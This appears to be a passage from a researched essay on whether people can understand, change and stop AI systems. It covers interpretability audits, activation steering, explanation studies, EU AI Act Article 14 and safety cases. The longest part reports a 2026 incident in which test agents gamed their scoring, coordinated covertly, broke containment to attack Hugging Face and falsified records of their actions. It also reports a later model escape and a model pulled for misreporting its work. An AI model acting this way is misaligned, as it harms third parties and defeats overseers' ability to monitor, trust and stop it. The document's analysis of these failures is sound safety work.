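A planted flaw may also be unusually easy to detect from inside the model. Narrow training tends to leave a concept active even when it is irrelevant to the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. Karvonen and colleagues tested behaviour that nobody had planted, such as Gemma's mistake about random numbers. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, first from the conversation alone and then with one of three tools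 for reading activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. One tool's outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This result has limits. The researchers didn't let the predictor intervene on the model, since that would nearly amount to running the experiment, and they chose behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain. Tools that read a model's internals are most useful when no prompt change can explain the behaviour. For example, editing a prompt can't show whether a model silently recognised a test, so Anthropic altered the model's internal activity instead. Still, if a tool gives wrong answers when people can check them, they have less reason to trust its other answers.

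Later work found that auditors depend on what models state in their outputs. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) describes audits of clinical models with planted biases. The auditing agent found biases about race most often and age least often. The more often a model's output mentioned its bias, the more often the agent found it without internal tools (correlation 0.79). A model that acts on a bias but never mentions it is therefore harder to catch and more worrying.

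### Most problems by 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that he hoped interpretability would become a "brain scan" for AI models, a check-up that would probably find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Engineers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again, as doctors do with MRI. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". Amodei's own forecast was more cautious: he would "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years. He cited the game with the reward model as early evidence, noting that some of the winning teams had made good use of interpretability.

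In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes recognised harmful intent in users' messages better than detectors built on sparse autoencoders, one of the main interpretability tools, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In May the team's leader, Neel Nanda, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that the field was not on course to produce highly reliable ways of detecting deception in very capable systems. Failing to find deception in a model doesn't show that there is none, because the tools miss an unknown part of what the model computes. Nanda thought black-box methods had serious weaknesses too, so he recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

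The two men both want the research to continue and think it can find real faults. They disagree about whether people will be able to rely on a scan that finds none.

So far the evidence favours Nanda's view. In late 2026, researchers can find a circuit and confirm that intervening on it changes a particular output, as they did with the Dallas example and the sum of 36 and 59. Once somebody has noticed a surprising behaviour, they can trace it to a feature, as OpenAI did with the models that became hostile after being trained on insecure code. But in AuditBench the agent did best with black-box tools, and on behaviour that nobody had planted, reading activations added nothing to reading the conversation. These tests mostly used small or medium-sized models and automated auditors, and Taylor's team thought in 2025 that people were still better at detection. Better tools or more skilful auditors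 could change this conclusion before the end of 2027.

It would still be hard to tell whether Anthropic had reached its goal, because showing that a method detects most of a model's problems requires knowing how many it missed. Researchers know this in an auditing game because they planted the problems themselves, but nobody knows it for problems that arise in ordinary training.

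## Testing whether people can change or stop the system

People have to try changing a system's behavior to find out whether they can. Good results, forecasts and explanations provide information about the system, but they don't show whether anyone can make it behave differently. An auditor who finds a fault in a model, for example, still has to fix it.

The tester first states the change they want, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. They make the change and run the old and new versions on the same fresh cases. Then they measure whether the change happened, what else changed, and whether it lasts.

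The lender, for instance, might want its network to refuse fewer people who have recently changed jobs. Its staff retrain the network without any employment data. Among 1,000 recent job-changers, refusals fall from 300 to 180, as intended. Among 1,000 people who have been in their jobs for years, refusals rise from 100 to 130, which is an unintended side effect. A year later, a new engineer retrains the network on the full records, and refusals of job-changers go back up to 290. The staff can detect the intended change, the side effect and the reversal from the network's inputs and outputs.

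They can test stopping the system in the same way. They first write down what counts as stopped, such as no new decisions within a minute and no half-finished payments. Then they give the order without warning on a busy afternoon and check whether anything is still running.

### Instructions, training and steering

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) compares the three main ways people change language models. They can give the model different instructions, fine-tune it, or alter its activations as it runs, which researchers call steering.

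| Means | What people change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text the model reads | As long as the text is there |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Until later training undoes it |
| Steering | The activations | As long as someone keeps applying it |

None of these requires an explanation of how the model works. Someone who writes an instruction only has to know what they want, and someone who fine-tunes a model supplies examples and lets the computer adjust the weights. Even steering can be done by recipe. In the simplest version, researchers record a model's activations on texts that express a concept and on texts that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

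v = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

While the model runs, they add this direction to its activations h, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + α·v

Suppose two neurons' activations average (3, 1) on texts about bridges and (1, 1) on other texts. The difference, v, is (2, 0). If the activations are (1, 2) while the model is writing a recipe, steering with strength 1 adds v and changes them to (3, 2), and the recipe may then mention a bridge.

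The Golden Gate Bridge model was an early public example, though Anthropic derived the steering direction from a sparse autoencoder rather than two averages. The company put the model online for a day in May 2024. When people asked about its physical form, its replies identified it as the bridge.

Steering can easily change more than intended. If formal writing has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the same two neurons, steering raises its strength from 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 to 3.4, so the recipe may also become more formal. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three real models, but found that the similarity of two directions explained at most 23% of the effect. Sometimes steering behaviour A strengthened B while steering B weakened A. Similarity can't explain this difference, because A is exactly as similar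 to B as B is to A.

Before anyone steered the model, the researchers could still predict which side effects would be largest and whether each would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. People controlling the model can use these predictions to rule out a risky change without trying it.

### Locating a fact and changing it

If control depended on understanding how a model works inside, knowing where the model stores a fact should help people change it. Researchers had looked for that location by garbling the input until the model lost the right answer, then restoring its original activations one location at a time and noting where the answer came back. This pointed to certain middle layers.

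In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether those were the best layers to edit. The method did not help identify which layer to change when replacing one fact with another. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In one of these, the location found by the method was related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

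A likely reason is that information passes through many layers before reaching the output, and people can alter it at several of them, including layers well after the one where it is stored. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Usha Bhalla and colleagues judged interpretability methods by whether people could use them to change a model's output. If a method labels part of a model's activity as a concept, strengthening that part should make the concept appear in the text, and the text should still make sense. Success varied by concept and model, and the changes often made the text less coherent. Asking the model for the concept tended to work better.

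*AxBench* (2025) reached a similar result with 500 concepts. Plain instructions steered models better than any internal method, fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders did poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and label the features, steering with those features worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

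### Side effects in 2026

Newer methods have partly reversed the *AxBench* result. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte trained a steering method to imitate how an instruction changes a model's activations, varying the steering strength from word to word. Their best version, which acts on every layer, beat instructions on all three models in one comparison and on three of four in another.

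In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) then ran a wider set of tests on 23 methods, including that one. They measured how strongly each method made a concept appear and how it affected the model's fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusal of harmful requests. The figures below are for the smaller of their two models, with prompts in English. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency.

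| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by an AI for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of two averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The strongest steering method expressed the concept more clearly than instructions did, but its answers followed the user's request less closely. On both models, any steering method that beat the tailored instructions also caused more side effects overall.

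The side effects also grew when Yang and colleagues gave the smaller model prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most methods still produced the concept, but 11 of the 13 lost more relevance than in English. For the method that uses the difference of two averages, the loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61. Someone who had tested only in English would have known that the change worked but badly underestimated the loss of relevance in other languages.

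The 2026 evidence mostly confirms that people can change a model's behaviour without understanding its internal workings, and that access to those workings doesn't by itself give them better control. This counts against the strict reading of Yampolskiy's premise. However, the experiments asked for harmless things, such as mentioning a certain topic, and nothing in the models' training had given them a strong tendency to do the opposite. For control, this limitation matters more than the models' small size.

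An instruction relies on the network to carry it out, so it can fail if training has taught the network to pursue something else. Steering depends less on whether the model follows instructions, which is why Anthropic used it on models that recognised when they were being tested. Cutting the power does not depend on whether the model follows instructions.

### Would anyone overrule it?

Being able to overrule a system gives a person little control if they approve whatever it recommends. To test whether explanations help people reject bad recommendations, researchers give people AI advice that is sometimes wrong, show an explanation to only some of them, and count how often each group rejects the wrong advice.

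*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw only an AI model's predictions, and others also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One tended to report pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

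On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| AI advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, and the difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to +7.2). The clinicians could ignore the model and had some evidence that it was relying on the wrong things, but they often followed it anyway.

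In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. This can make people's decisions more accurate while weakening their oversight of the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers by five percentage points. People then accept four more right answers and one more wrong one, so they make three fewer mistakes overall but catch one fewer of the AI's errors.

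Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, where checking the AI's answer unaided would have taken a lot of effort, a clear explanation made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Anyone can see whether a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but a highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't let a doctor check the AI's answer in this way.

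Two meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, found no clear benefit from explaining an AI's advice. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) found that people with explained AI advice did better than people with no AI, but no better than people who got the same advice unexplained. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and adding explanations made no significant difference. When people were better than the AI at the task, working with it improved their results. This suggests that an overseer needs independent skill at the task.

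These experiments measured accuracy in short tasks, often with volunteers who had little at stake. The results may understate how accurate a trained reviewer with enough time can be. They may also overstate accuracy in routine work, since a loan officer reading the three-hundredth file of the week is probably less alert than someone in a half-hour study.

### Article 14

European law relies heavily on such reviewers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

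- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the article would cover our lender's network. The article requires the lender's staff to understand the system's abilities and limits, but not to explain what its weights do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires a similarly modest understanding. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

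The oversight duties in Article 14 were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

A lender could formally comply by giving its reviewers a manual, a warning about over-reliance and an override button. The experiments above suggest that it should also test whether they use the button well. It could add 50 wrong refusals to their ordinary work, while protecting the applicants' interests. If the reviewers reverse 30 of these (60%) but only 5% of the correct refusals, they can tell the two apart reasonably well. If they reverse 60% of both, they are not distinguishing wrong refusals from correct ones. If they reverse nothing, the button is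 not correcting any errors.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The direct damage was limited, but the incident is unusually well documented, and each of the checks described so far gave people a chance to catch it.

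OpenAI had foreseen the general danger. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access or communicate with one another, and the company had worked hard to find and fix reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers didn't intend. It also had warnings of this particular problem. An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, according to OpenAI, but the people who led the response to a security problem on 5 July didn't know about this. They fixed the faults they could see, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed.

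| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI starts new tests with tens of thousands of agents, and some of them set up another message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack winds down |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
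| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Most of the later dates come from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover who was behind it. It could have ended the agents' runs at any time, but it didn't know there was anything to stop. The investigators couldn't establish why so many runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI reports that agents went on to break into some of its own systems between 13 and 19 July.

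Those investigators were two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The test results would not have revealed the problem, because the agents' false answers would have earned full marks. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. They wrote that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answer, and much of what they did next, including the attack, was an attempt to get round that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check.

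The agents' written reasoning was much more revealing. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then noted that it might still achieve the goal. Others declined to take part. A person or program reading this in real time would have had good reason to stop the test, without knowing how the agents worked inside. OpenAI's monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

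Like the software company in the discussion of control theory, OpenAI could act on its system but didn't know what its agents were doing. That knowledge is part of what Yampolskiy says a controller needs. OpenAI didn't need to know how a network turns numbers into a plan to attack somebody.

### What people could explain afterwards

The investigators could explain a great deal about the agents' behavior from the reasons the agents gave. Early reports said that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to the test. After reading the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models using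 misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

It gives two main causes for the incident. Cheating had worked in earlier training runs, so training had strengthened it, and the agents kept trying to solve tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 989 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model before the incident, and according to ITPro, those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning sometimes turned to riskier strategies.

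This explanation is plausible and makes testable predictions. If unsolvable tasks were a cause, the same model should attack less often when every task has a solution, or when it is allowed to give up. But METR couldn't run the main model again because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Making the model inaccessible was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of the explanation.

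The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, investigators can reconstruct what happened but can say much less about whether it will happen again.

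The records were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. About 7% of the records also contained places where an agent had falsified what it had done. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it can't rule out having missed others.

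### Pauses, and a faster stop

Then, in August, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring, in which small programs inspect a model's activations at every word or part of a word it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Like a probe, the monitoring can raise an alarm without explaining it. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

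The time for which a misbehaving system keeps running has three parts:

total = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

Under the August rules, an alert should go out within 30 minutes after monitoring flags a concern. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own off switch.

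That makes roughly an hour, compared with nine days in July. Almost all of the improvement comes from noticing sooner. A 35-second stop on its own would have made no difference in July, because nobody would have given the order to stop. The hour begins only when the monitoring flags something, so there is no deadline if the monitoring misses the behaviour. These figures are also OpenAI's own targets, not measured response times.

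An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. A model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI was able to stop, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days even though this weakened its competitive position. But its containment had failed again, about two months after an earlier incident prompted the company to strengthen it.

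Later that month, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission, according to an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Black-box testing, a forecast of how the model would behave with users, and the authority to cancel were enough to stop the release, without an explanation of the mechanism behind the model's behavior.

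### Arguing for safety before the run

A pause deals with a danger that somebody has already noticed. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to make the case for safety earlier, by producing structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

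A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to explain why the evidence supports continuing and can't continue just because nobody has found a problem. For a training run, the developer might claim that the model can't reach the internet, support the claim with the results of attempts to break out, and explain why it thinks those attempts were as capable as any the model could make.

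The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the proposed measures. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and refuse to proceed if that rate exceeds a set level. They should keep records that agents can't alter. The programs that grade a model shouldn't see its written reasoning, so that the reasoning remains an independent check. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers could each veto the training run, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

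Several of these measures respond directly to what happened in July. An automatic pause, for instance, doesn't depend on the right person hearing about the right warning. But the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model, and everyone with a veto would work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

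OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases. It also says that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. The company no longer relies on containment alone, and a model has to pass a safety review at each stage, from research to internal use to public release.

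On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Yampolskiy's position is similar, but he wants a permanent ban, while Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safeguards improve and people's own abilities grow.

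Under the proposal, a developer that wanted to cross the first limit would have to show that it can reliably monitor what its model does, but would not have to explain how the model works. Developers would judge how close they were to the limit partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
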